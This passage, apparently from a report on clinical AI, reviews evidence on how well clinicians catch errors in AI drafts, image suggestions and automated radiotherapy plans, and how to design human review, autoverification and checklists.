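Doctors seem to rely on drafts less in real use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in real-world pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. In one live trial described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*,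 doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages. Doctors might therefore send fewer wrong drafts unedited than in Biro's test, though an edited message can still contain the error.

A pilot of AI-drafted visit notes at the University of California, Davis, gives a better idea of how often real drafts are wrong. The software listened to 31 doctors' consultations and wrote the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the doctors' verdicts on 356 drafts. The doctors judged that 18% of the drafts left something out, 11.5% contained something made up, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor had never given.

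In separate data on 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% unedited. Many of those notes may have needed no changes, since doctors reported no problems in two thirds of the drafts they assessed. But doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the true error rate may be higher. The pilot also did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

People can be good at correcting this kind of text. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor can check a note against their memory of the visit, but a physicist has no memory of what the margin was supposed to be. The review also warns that omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

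Draft radiology reports contain many errors for reviewers to catch. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large evaluation of chest X-ray reports in which readers judged that 18.5% of AI drafts had missed a finding, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' own reports. Even without AI, experienced radiologists who double-read reports miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. None of these figures measures how often a radiologist would correct a wrong AI draft.

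### Wrong suggestions about images

In an often-cited 2023 experiment on wrong AI advice in imaging, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the study team had invented them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

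According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, down from 79.7%. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez accepts this as evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening. The software was imaginary, no patient depended on the answers, and the error rate was far higher than in real systems.

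A missing suggestion can mislead people too. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Some researchers study the errors that a real model makes on its own. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with a model's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The model was accurate on about half the images and often far from the correct percentage on the rest.

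The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, participants who had been right alone followed the model to the wrong side, and in 29 others, participants followed it from the wrong side to the right one. AI assistance caused slightly more harmful than helpful switches across the threshold, although it brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

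There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but time pressure made them worse. The average estimate in those cases was 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it.

The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. A simple model of this treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

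final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

If w is 0, the person ignored the AI, and if it is 1, the person copied it. Rosbach's team fitted a similar model with separate weights for the participants' earlier estimates and the AI's, which did not have to add up to 1. The weights were 0.55 for the participants' estimates and 0.44 for the AI's. Under time pressure they were 0.50 and 0.48. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would typically end up near 30%, on the wrong side of the threshold if the first estimate was right. That person neither accepted nor rejected the AI's answer, so a test that records only those two outcomes would miss the change.

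Moving halfway towards advice can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either. Some of the switches are also hard to interpret, because everyone did the unaided round first and nobody repeated the task without AI. A few people with estimates near 25% would probably have changed sides on a second attempt even without AI.

AI helped pathologists more than it harmed them in a study of throat biopsies. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 slides with and without a real model. Their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with AI. The model missed six of the 39 cancers, and the pathologists caught these in 29 of 48 readings (60%). In five of the other 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer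 without AI. The software had marked all six wrong predictions as low-confidence, but less experienced pathologists still followed some of them.

### Wrong advice from language models

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

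*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Those averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group with flawed advice scored about 62% on the cases where that advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it shows that training did not prevent the problem, but it can't show whether training reduced it.

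*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a model made by itself. The system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

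When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. These samples are small. The physicians also judged for themselves whether a source supported CORA's answer, and someone already persuaded by CORA may have been more willing to say that it did. Still, the result gives clinics reason to doubt that citations make review safe.

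Other studies suggest that the problem isn't universal or unique to AI. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, although they were more susceptible when its output appeared early. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

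### Why the results differ so much

The experiments used different errors, at different rates, in settings that departed from normal work in different ways:

| Task | Source of the errors | Share of cases wrong | Main difference from normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate plans | Planted wrong entries | 25% | No request form to consult |
| Patient messages | Planted wrong or missing advice | 22% | Simulated messages |
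| Mammograms | Planted wrong ratings | 30%, after ten correct | Imaginary AI |
| Written cases with ChatGPT-4o | Planted wrong advice | 50% | No patient to question |
| Tumour-cell estimates | The model's own errors | About 50% | Ten-second countdown for half |
| Throat biopsies | The model's own errors | 15% of cancers | No patient history |
| Dermatology questions | The model's own errors | About 12% | Multiple-choice questions |

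The kind of error probably explains much of the variation. Anyone who compares a prescription with the protocol can see that 66 is not 60, whereas checking a margin takes careful measurement. When a message omits advice, nothing on the screen looks wrong. A single catch rate for "AI errors" would therefore mean very little, so a clinic should report a separate rate for each type.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A doctor working alone would be right about 70 of those 100, but after seeing the system's answers switches 20 of the 70 to a wrong answer and is right about only 50. Three different percentages describe this doctor:

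- The catch rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%.
- The share of correct judgments that the system overturned is 20 out of 70, or 29%.
- Harmful switches make up 20 out of 1,000 cases, or 2%.

Rosbach's 7% is a percentage of the third kind, so it does not mean that pathologists caught 93% of the model's errors. This kind of percentage is low whenever the system is accurate, even if people respond badly to its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which harmful switches of the strictest kind occurred in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so 10% of its errors led to such a switch.

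### Whether planted errors are too easy or too hard

A planted-error test usually contains far more errors than normal work. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false alarm from the software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, again planted errors in three of six recommendations.

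Frequent errors in a test can make reviewers look better than they are. People object more readily when errors are common, and finding one mistake makes them look harder for the next. The earlier reviewer, who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible, caught about 10% of errors when 1% of plans were wrong. In a test where a quarter of plans were wrong, that reviewer would catch 67%. Real reviewers worry more about missing errors, so their catch rate should fall less sharply when errors are rarer. They may also be more careful than usual during a test because someone is watching.

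Other features of a test make reviewers look worse. The organisers may choose subtle errors because obvious ones seem uninteresting. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, would catch 57.5% of errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but 87.5% at work if 90% of the errors there were obvious. People in a simulation may also be using unfamiliar software, be unable to question the patient or a colleague, and try less hard because nobody can be hurt.

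A clinic can correct for the mix of errors by measuring each type separately and weighting the results by how common each type is in practice. Correcting for the frequency of errors is harder, because the size of its effect on reviewers is unknown. The clinic could measure this effect directly by repeating the test with rarer errors, but that would take much longer. Testing a reviewer on 20 errors takes 80 plans if a quarter are wrong and 2,000 if 1% are. At half an hour per plan, that is 40 hours of work compared with 1,000.

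A poor result may therefore be more informative than a good one. Two of Court's physicists never checked margins when four of the 20 were wrong, and they seem unlikely to start if wrong margins become rarer. A high catch rate in a similar test would not show how well the same people catch errors in routine work, when they have seen nothing wrong for months.

### How precise a small test is

Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 56%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more. If it were 94%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or fewer. Larger tests narrow the range slowly:

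| Errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Even when reviewers catch every error in a test, their true detection rate remains uncertain. If they catch all n errors, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is the rate p for which pⁿ = 0.025. This limit is 83% for 20 out of 20, but only 40% for 4 out of 4, which three of Court's physicists scored.

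Comparing two tests takes even more planted errors. A clinic that wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors reviewers catch needs to plant about 80 errors before the change and another 80 after it.

These calculations assume that each catch is independent of the others, which is often untrue when a few people review many cases. Court's five physicists had 20 chances to catch a wrong margin and caught 12, a rate of 60%. Treating those chances as independent gives an interval of 36% to 81%. But each physicist caught either all four or none, depending on whether they checked margins. The test is effectively a sample of five people, three of whom check margins, which gives an interval of 15% to 95%. To narrow it, the clinic would need to test more physicists, because giving the same five another hundred wrong margins would hardly help.

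## Choosing which steps to automate and where to keep a person

The physicists in Court's study caught most wrong prescriptions but could not reliably catch wrong margins. A clinic should have people check the things they check well and find another safeguard for the rest. It also has to decide whether people at each step will rework every output, approve every output, or see only the cases that the software flags.

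### The debate over radiotherapy planning

In *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), two medical physicists debate whether designers of automated planning systems should minimise human intervention. Carlos Cardenas thinks they should, and Joseph Harms disagrees.

Cardenas notes that even with clear instructions, human planners produce plans of widely varying quality, so the dose to a patient's healthy organs depends partly on who did the planning. Software can reduce this variation. In one experiment, seven planners made prostate plans for 15 patients with and without a program that predicts achievable doses from earlier plans, and the program roughly halved the spread in quality. In another, which covered 50 head-and-neck patients, doctors who didn't know how each plan was made judged 88% of the automated plans usable without changes, compared with 78% of the plans the patients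 had actually received.

Cardenas cites *Automatic treatment planning improves the clinical quality of head and neck cancer* (Hansen, Bertelsen and colleagues, 2016). In that study, a Danish hospital planned treatment for 30 consecutive patients twice, once by hand and once with automatic planning software. Three senior oncologists compared the plans without knowing which was which, and chose the automatic one for 29 patients. The automatic plans took an average of 32 minutes of a planner's time, compared with 64 for the manual ones.

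Harms replies that people who never adjust automated plans will not learn how the software behaves or when it fails, and will find it easier to blame the algorithm for a mistake. At Harms's previous hospital, automatic plans were about as good as manual ones, but became better when a planner stepped in during optimisation. Harms also cites a Dutch hospital where 74% of automated breast plans met every dose goal without edits and 86% did after small edits. Some patients also need an unusual compromise. Someone with scarred lungs may need a lower lung dose even if another organ gets more, and a system designed to run without human intervention might not allow that.

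Both debaters use a survey of 34 Californian dosimetrists, *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation* (Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues, 2022), in which 62% said automated plans were hard to modify, which limited their usefulness. Harms concludes that designers should make plans easier to adjust, and Cardenas that they should make plans that rarely need adjusting. Cardenas sees support for this in the Dutch figures, since three quarters of those plans needed no help. In reply, Harms accepts that manual plans vary and that automation can make them more consistent, but denies that this requires keeping planners out.

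The original studies pose problems for both of them. In the Danish comparison, a planner fine-tuned every automatic plan by hand before the oncologists saw it, so the oncologists' preference for the automatic plan in 29 cases is evidence for software and a planner working together. The one manual plan the oncologists chose was for an unusual thyroid cancer, where the target extended low enough to expose a lot of lung. That fits Harms's view that unusual patients need a planner.

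The Dutch study, *Evaluation of a clinically introduced deep learning model for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2023), supports Cardenas's view more than Harms's. Of the first 50 plans, 37 met every goal, but planners still adjusted 13 of those 37. Harms sees these adjustments as human judgement that dose figures leave out. Bakx's team found that they slightly lowered the highest doses in the target but did not change the average dose to the heart or lungs, and concluded that planners needed to be taught which adjustments matter.

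Both sides of the debate want an oncologist to set the aims, clinicians to approve the plan, and staff to learn how the software fails. Cardenas calls this "automation with guardrails", and Harms says that automatic planning should "raise the floor for plan quality, not set the ceiling". They disagree about whether a human planner should routinely work on the plan between the prescription and the final approval. Harms's strongest argument is that this work makes people better supervisors, but neither debater cites a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch with or without it.

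A planner can also step in partway through. Stanford's head-and-neck software, described in *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), sets up the beams and dose goals in under five minutes, then stops so that a planner can check them. It starts the optimisation only after this check, and that takes up to an hour on an ordinary workstation. Users found the pause especially helpful for patients with unusual anatomy. The paper also cites an earlier study in which doctors selected 83% of machine-made plans in a simulation, but only 61% once real patients would receive them. This is a reason to give less weight to tests in which nobody will receive the chosen plan. The Danish comparison did not have this weakness, because the oncologists were choosing plans for their patients' actual treatment.

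### Which edits change the treatment

The Dutch hospital has since measured which human edits are worth making. *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* (van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2026) replanned treatment for 101 earlier patients with different amounts of human editing. The team judged every plan against the outlines doctors had approved at the time.

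| What people edited | Plans meeting all six dose goals | Plans with an estimated chance of tumour control below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 23% |
| Target outline | 60% | 0% |
| Target and organ outlines | 59% | 0% |
| All outlines and the dose plan | 88% | 1% |

Correcting the target outline made a large difference for nearly a quarter of patients, while correcting the organ outlines made no clinically relevant difference for any of them. Adjusting the dose plans helped many more of them meet their goals, but the improvements were often tiny and barely changed the estimated chance of curing the cancer or harming the heart and lungs. Those estimates come from mathematical models, and the study covered one simple treatment at one hospital. Correcting organ outlines could matter much more in the head and neck, where organs lie right beside the tumour.

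The team proposes that the software outline and plan without stopping, and that an oncologist then decide what needs work. It estimates that 43% of patients would need no changes, 26% would need only a corrected target and a new automatic plan, and 32% would need a planner. Staff estimated that these routes would take 20, 25 and about 75 minutes of active work, compared with 85 minutes now, saving an average of 45 minutes per patient.

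That saving depends on choosing the right route for each patient. The researchers could do this because they already had the approved outlines. An oncologist using the new process would not have them, and a wrong target, like a wrong margin, may not show up in the plan's dose figures. The team looked for a link between the outlines' geometry and the dose, which might have shown which corrections mattered, but found none. Until someone finds a reliable warning sign, an oncologist has to look at every target.

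### Editing, approving or seeing only exceptions

The levels of automation described earlier put editing and approving in the same place, at level 5, but they are very different jobs.

| Arrangement | Time it takes | Errors a person can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits every output | Most | Those that show up while reworking the case | Edits vary between people, and many change nothing important |
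| A person approves every output | Less | Those the reviewer thinks to look for | Approval can become a formality |
| A person sees only exceptions | Least | Those that trigger a flag | Nobody sees an error that looks normal |

Harms says that people look more closely at a plan when they have to work on it. That is plausible for a target outline, because correcting one means comparing it with the scan slice by slice. It is less convincing for text, because in Biro's test of drafted messages, at least four doctors edited each wrong draft and left the mistake in.

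A clinic can choose a different arrangement for each step. For example, an oncologist could edit every target, a planner could rework only the plans that miss their goals, and a physicist could approve every plan. Having staff review only the exceptions saves the most time, but the clinic needs a reliable way to identify them.

### How laboratories pick out exceptions

Hospital laboratories do this on a large scale. A specialist traditionally checks each blood test result before the doctor sees it. With autoverification, software releases a result that passes a set of rules and holds the rest for the specialist. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month:

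- **Quality control.** The laboratory regularly tests samples with known values. If those readings drift, the software stops releasing results.
- **Sample problems.** The analyser reports clots, damaged blood cells and mechanical faults.
- **Range check.** The result must fall within set limits, usually the normal range plus an allowance for measurement error. A dangerously abnormal result always goes to a person.
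- **Delta check.** The result must not differ too much from the patient's last one, if that is less than 90 days old.
- **Consistency check.** Related results must make sense together. Direct bilirubin, for example, is part of total bilirubin and cannot exceed it.

The delta check needs a definition of "too much". Two results from a healthy person will differ a little because the analyser is imperfect and the body changes from day to day. If CV_A is the analyser's typical variation and CV_W is the person's, both in per cent, the largest change that the laboratory accepts is

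1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and 1.96 so that about 95% of ordinary changes fall within the limit. For potassium the limit is 14.4%. If a patient's potassium rises from 4.0 to 4.7 mmol/L, the software holds the second result because the rise is 17.5%, even though both values are normal. The change may be real, or the tube may contain someone else's blood.

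Consistency checks can also find faults when no single result looks unusual. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* gives as examples a drug that interferes with a test and an analyser that draws up the sample badly.

At the Turkish hospital, 71% of results went out without a person checking them, but only 21% of tubes needed no check at all. A tube goes to the specialist if even one of its results is held, and most tubes go through several tests. If a tube had five tests, each with an independent 71% chance of passing, all five would pass only 18% of the time. A laboratory with fewer tests per tube and higher pass rates can clear a much larger share of tubes without review. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, which covered four clotting tests, each test passed more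 than 90% of the time and about 79% of whole samples needed no review. A hospital told that software "handles 71% of results" should ask how many patients' reports a person still has to open.

Doctors' typical wait fell modestly, from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software released a result that a specialist would have held, because nobody compared the two decisions for every sample. While staff were still checking everything, the specialists noticed that small changes in voltage or water quality were slightly shifting the salt readings. The shifts were too small to break any rule, so the software kept approving the results. The laboratory then tightened its limits. If the specialists had been seeing only the held results, they might never have noticed the problem.

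The software also lacked information a specialist would use. It often could not tell whether a patient had fasted, so it held more than half of all glucose results. Holding too many results wastes time but is much safer than releasing too many.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Software can also determine how much human attention each case gets, while a person still reviews every case. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to a partly automated one.

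In the new method that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.

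| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. This is strong evidence that a partly automated process can do better than the manual one it replaces, because the trial randomly assigned women to each method and followed them for two years.

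The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, however. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are those that came to light between screenings or within two years. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, which is the purpose of screening, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which gives some support to the explanation that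 they were caught early.

The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from sorting the scans, showing the score or marking suspicious areas. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that sorting scans by risk generally kept detection about the same and reduced the number of women called back. Detection may have improved more in two American studies in which radiologists saw the marks while reading, but the result was too uncertain to rely on.

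### What happens when the easy cases go

Automation usually takes the easy cases first, so the share of cases it handles can be a poor guide to the work it saves. Suppose a department reviews 10,000 cases, of which 7,000 take one minute each and 3,000 take four:

7,000 × 1 + 3,000 × 4 = 19,000 minutes

If software takes over the easy 70% of cases, it saves 7,000 of the 19,000 minutes, or 37%. The average case left for a person then takes 4 minutes instead of 1.9.

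A department that had ten reviewers would still need more than six. If a manager cut the staff by 70% to match the drop in cases, the three remaining reviewers would each have more than twice as much work as before. The remaining staff may also need more experience. In the Swedish trial, only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read scans alone (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

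The work also becomes more tiring. A reviewer used to get through about 32 cases an hour, nine or ten of them hard, with easy ones in between. Now all 15 cases in an hour are hard. If fatigue lengthens each one from four minutes to five, the saving falls from 37% to 21%. At six minutes and 20 seconds per case, the department saves no time. Glancing at each of the 7,000 easy cases for 15 seconds would also cut the original saving to 28%.

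The reviewer will also see a higher share of abnormal cases. If 300 of the 10,000 cases are abnormal, with 270 among the hard cases and 30 among the easy ones, the share in the reviewer's pile rises from 3% to 9%. That should help, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But nobody now looks at the 30 abnormal cases among the easy ones. If reviewers used to catch 60% of those, the department loses 18 catches. To make up for them, reviewers would have to raise their catch rate on the hard cases from, say, 80% to 87%, which they may not manage when tired.

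Sorting cases without releasing any can instead make cancer rarer among the scans that only one radiologist reads. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, scans with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening. If 10,000 scans include 50 such cancers, and 44 of them are among the 1,000 highest scores, the radiologists who double-read those 1,000 scans will find a cancer in about one of every 23. The other 9,000 scans, each read by one radiologist, will include only six cancers, or one in 1,500, compared with one in 200 before sorting. The low-prevalence effect should be strongest in this group, where no second radiologist can catch a miss.

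*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how many more cancers screening would miss if nobody read the examinations with the lowest AI scores. In a sample of 13,896 examinations that deliberately included many cancers, 3,049 had the lowest score, and 26 of these were cancers. Radiologists had found three of the 26 at screening, out of 949 cancers they found in the whole sample. The other 23 were interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found either. Leaving the lowest-scoring examinations unread would therefore have saved about a fifth of the reading work and missed three cancers that radiologists found.

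### Where to keep a person

Whether a person belongs at a step depends on whether the clinic can reverse an error, how visible the error is, whether the reviewer has independent information, and how much time there is.

A check matters more when the step after it cannot be undone. A clinic can correct any mistake in a radiotherapy plan before the first session with some delay, but it cannot take back radiation that a patient has received. The last full check therefore has to come before treatment starts. It matters most when the patient gets the whole dose in one session, because with twenty sessions staff can still notice an error and adjust the rest.

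The other three show whether a person is likely to help. A reviewer can see that an outline misses part of a tumour, but a 3 mm margin looks much like a 4 mm one. A reviewer with independent information, such as an oncologist who has examined the patient, can find errors that someone with only the software's output cannot. The reviewer also needs time to use that information. Some clinics adapt the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table, which leaves only minutes to check it, so staff should settle as much as possible beforehand.

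Applied to breast or prostate planning, these tests suggest something like this:

| Step | How visible is an error? | What else can a person draw on? | Who should do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Hard to see if the dose is a common one | The oncologist's own intention | The oncologist enters the dose and confirms it on the finished plan |
| Target outline | Visible to an oncologist | Examination, biopsy, earlier scans | The oncologist checks every outline and corrects it where needed |
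| Organ outlines | Large errors are obvious | Little beyond the scan | A person looks for large errors, and corrects small ones where organs lie close to the target |
| Margin | Nearly invisible | The protocol | Software compares the margin with the protocol, and a person decides about any difference |
| Dose plan | Missed goals show in the figures | The patient's other illnesses | A planner reworks plans that miss their goals and plans for patients with special needs |

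Checking the margin is the clearest case for moving a person to a different step. It requires comparing two numbers, which is easy for software but was hard for Court's physicists. The software can do this only with the right protocol for the patient, so someone still has to choose the protocol.

Requiring a reviewer's signature adds very little safety when an error would do permanent harm and looks normal, and the reviewer has nothing to compare the output with and no time to investigate. The clinic should either give the reviewer a separate source of information and time to use it, or prove that the software is reliable enough to work without review. If it can do neither, it should leave the step to people.

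## Designing the review that remains

A reviewer at the right step can still miss an error if the important number is hard to find, most warnings are false, or they have only two minutes per case. A clinic can change all three conditions. It can also prevent some errors from reaching the reviewer, which is usually better.

### Six remedies for a wrong margin

Once it was clear that physics review could not be relied on to catch wrong margins, the participants in that study met to discuss what might work instead. Court and colleagues list six proposals in rough order of how effective the group expected them to be:

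| Proposal | How it should help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Default margins for each hospital | Nobody has to type the usual values | A patient who needs different margins gets the usual ones |
| An alert when someone changes a default | The user can correct a slip at once | People learn to click past it |
| A checklist | Reminds the reviewer to look at the margin | The reviewer ticks the box without measuring |
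| Automated verification in the clinic's own planning system | Software does the measuring | The value it compares with may be wrong |
| Setting expectations during training | Users learn that margin errors are dangerous and hard to see | Some users don't attend, and others forget |
| Warnings in the user guide | Users can look up the risk | Many people never read the guide |

The group ranked the proposals by opinion, and nobody has tested them against each other. Automated verification may deserve a higher rank, because software can easily compare a margin with the protocol, which the physicists could not do.

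The RPA's developers are adding default margins and the alert. Whether a default reduces errors depends on how many patients need a different value. Suppose users type the wrong margin for 20 of 1,000 patients when the form is blank. With a default, the main danger is that users forget to change it. If 50 patients need a different margin and users forget for a fifth of them, about 10 errors remain. If 200 patients need a different margin, there are about 40 errors, twice as many as with a blank form. A default is therefore more suitable for a margin that rarely varies than for a prescription that often does.

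The alert appears when someone changes the default, so a user who forgets to change it never sees a warning. The oncologist still has to confirm the values on the finished plan.

Designers of medical devices generally prefer to change the interface rather than train its users. Training reaches only the people who attend, and they forget the details, whereas a changed form affects everyone each time they use it. Written warnings are even weaker than training. But an interface change can work no better than training if reviewers have to notice and interpret it, which is why the labels and extra outlines that Court's team tried failed. Defaults and blocked entries avoid this problem because they work even when nobody notices them.

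### Checklists

In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), reviewers looked for planted errors in the RPA's plans, with and without a checklist. Half of the plans had an error, such as treatment on the wrong side of the body or a dose scaled too high or too low.

| Reviewers | Errors found without a checklist | Errors found with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
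| 8 physicists, 90-item list | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| 14 physics residents, 18-item list | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

All eight physicists reviewed ten plans without the list and then, two weeks later, ten others with it, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The study of residents avoided this problem by randomly assigning them to work with or without the list, but several residents in the checklist group dropped out, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Together, the two results make it likely that the checklist helped.

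The checklist came from the same risk analysis as the planted errors, so the study shows that reviewers find more errors when a checklist covers them. It provides little evidence about errors the checklist leaves out. The results do not include a count of false alarms, so the reviewers may also have queried more correct plans.

A checklist can direct reviewers' attention, but they still need the expertise to judge what they see. When the dose was wrongly scaled, 25% of physicists noticed without the checklist and 75% with it. When the dose did not properly cover the target, detection rose from 50% to 100% among physicists but only from zero to 17%, or one person in six, among residents. Nealon and colleagues suggest that the residents lacked the experience to judge what the target should look like.

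The first list, with 90 items, was too long. Most reviewers spent less than 30 minutes on a plan, which left under 20 seconds per item, and many items repeated checks the physicists already made. After 80% of the physicists complained, the team kept the 18 items that mattered most for automated plans. The study also shows why training is a weak safeguard. The researchers gave everyone videos and documents explaining how the RPA can fail, but only 60% of participants in the first study and 29% of the residents said they had gone through all of them.

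### Automated checks

Software can take over checklist items that only require comparing values. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that compares the planning system with the department's treatment records, checking more than fifty settings in about ten seconds.

The program found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans that were ready for physics review. It also found errors that physicists had missed in 37.1% of another 159 plans, which they had already checked and approved. Because these were different plans, the two figures do not show what share of errors the physicists caught. Most of the missed errors were minor. The most common problem was a mismatch between the positioning images the doctor had prescribed and those staff had scheduled. More serious errors included wrong instructions for moving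 the patient into position.

How many errors such a program finds depends on what its developers thought to check. When the team added the comparison of positioning images, the share of plans in which the program found an error rose from about 25% to 55%. Those mismatches had probably been there all along. People still have to judge whether the planner used the right scan, whether the outlines are good, whether the plan matches the doctor's intention and whether earlier radiotherapy matters.

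Comparing two databases also cannot reveal an error they share, for the same reason that a barcode scan could not reveal the Septra error. A stronger check recalculates the answer by a different method, as the RPA does by using a second program to look for the isocentre.

### Errors that two systems share

Two programs can still fail on the same patients. Suppose an outlining program and a second program that checks it are each badly wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients. If their failures are unrelated, both will be wrong for only two or three patients. But if both do badly on patients with metal hips, they may fail together on 40. If their wrong outlines are also similar, comparing them will not reveal the error.

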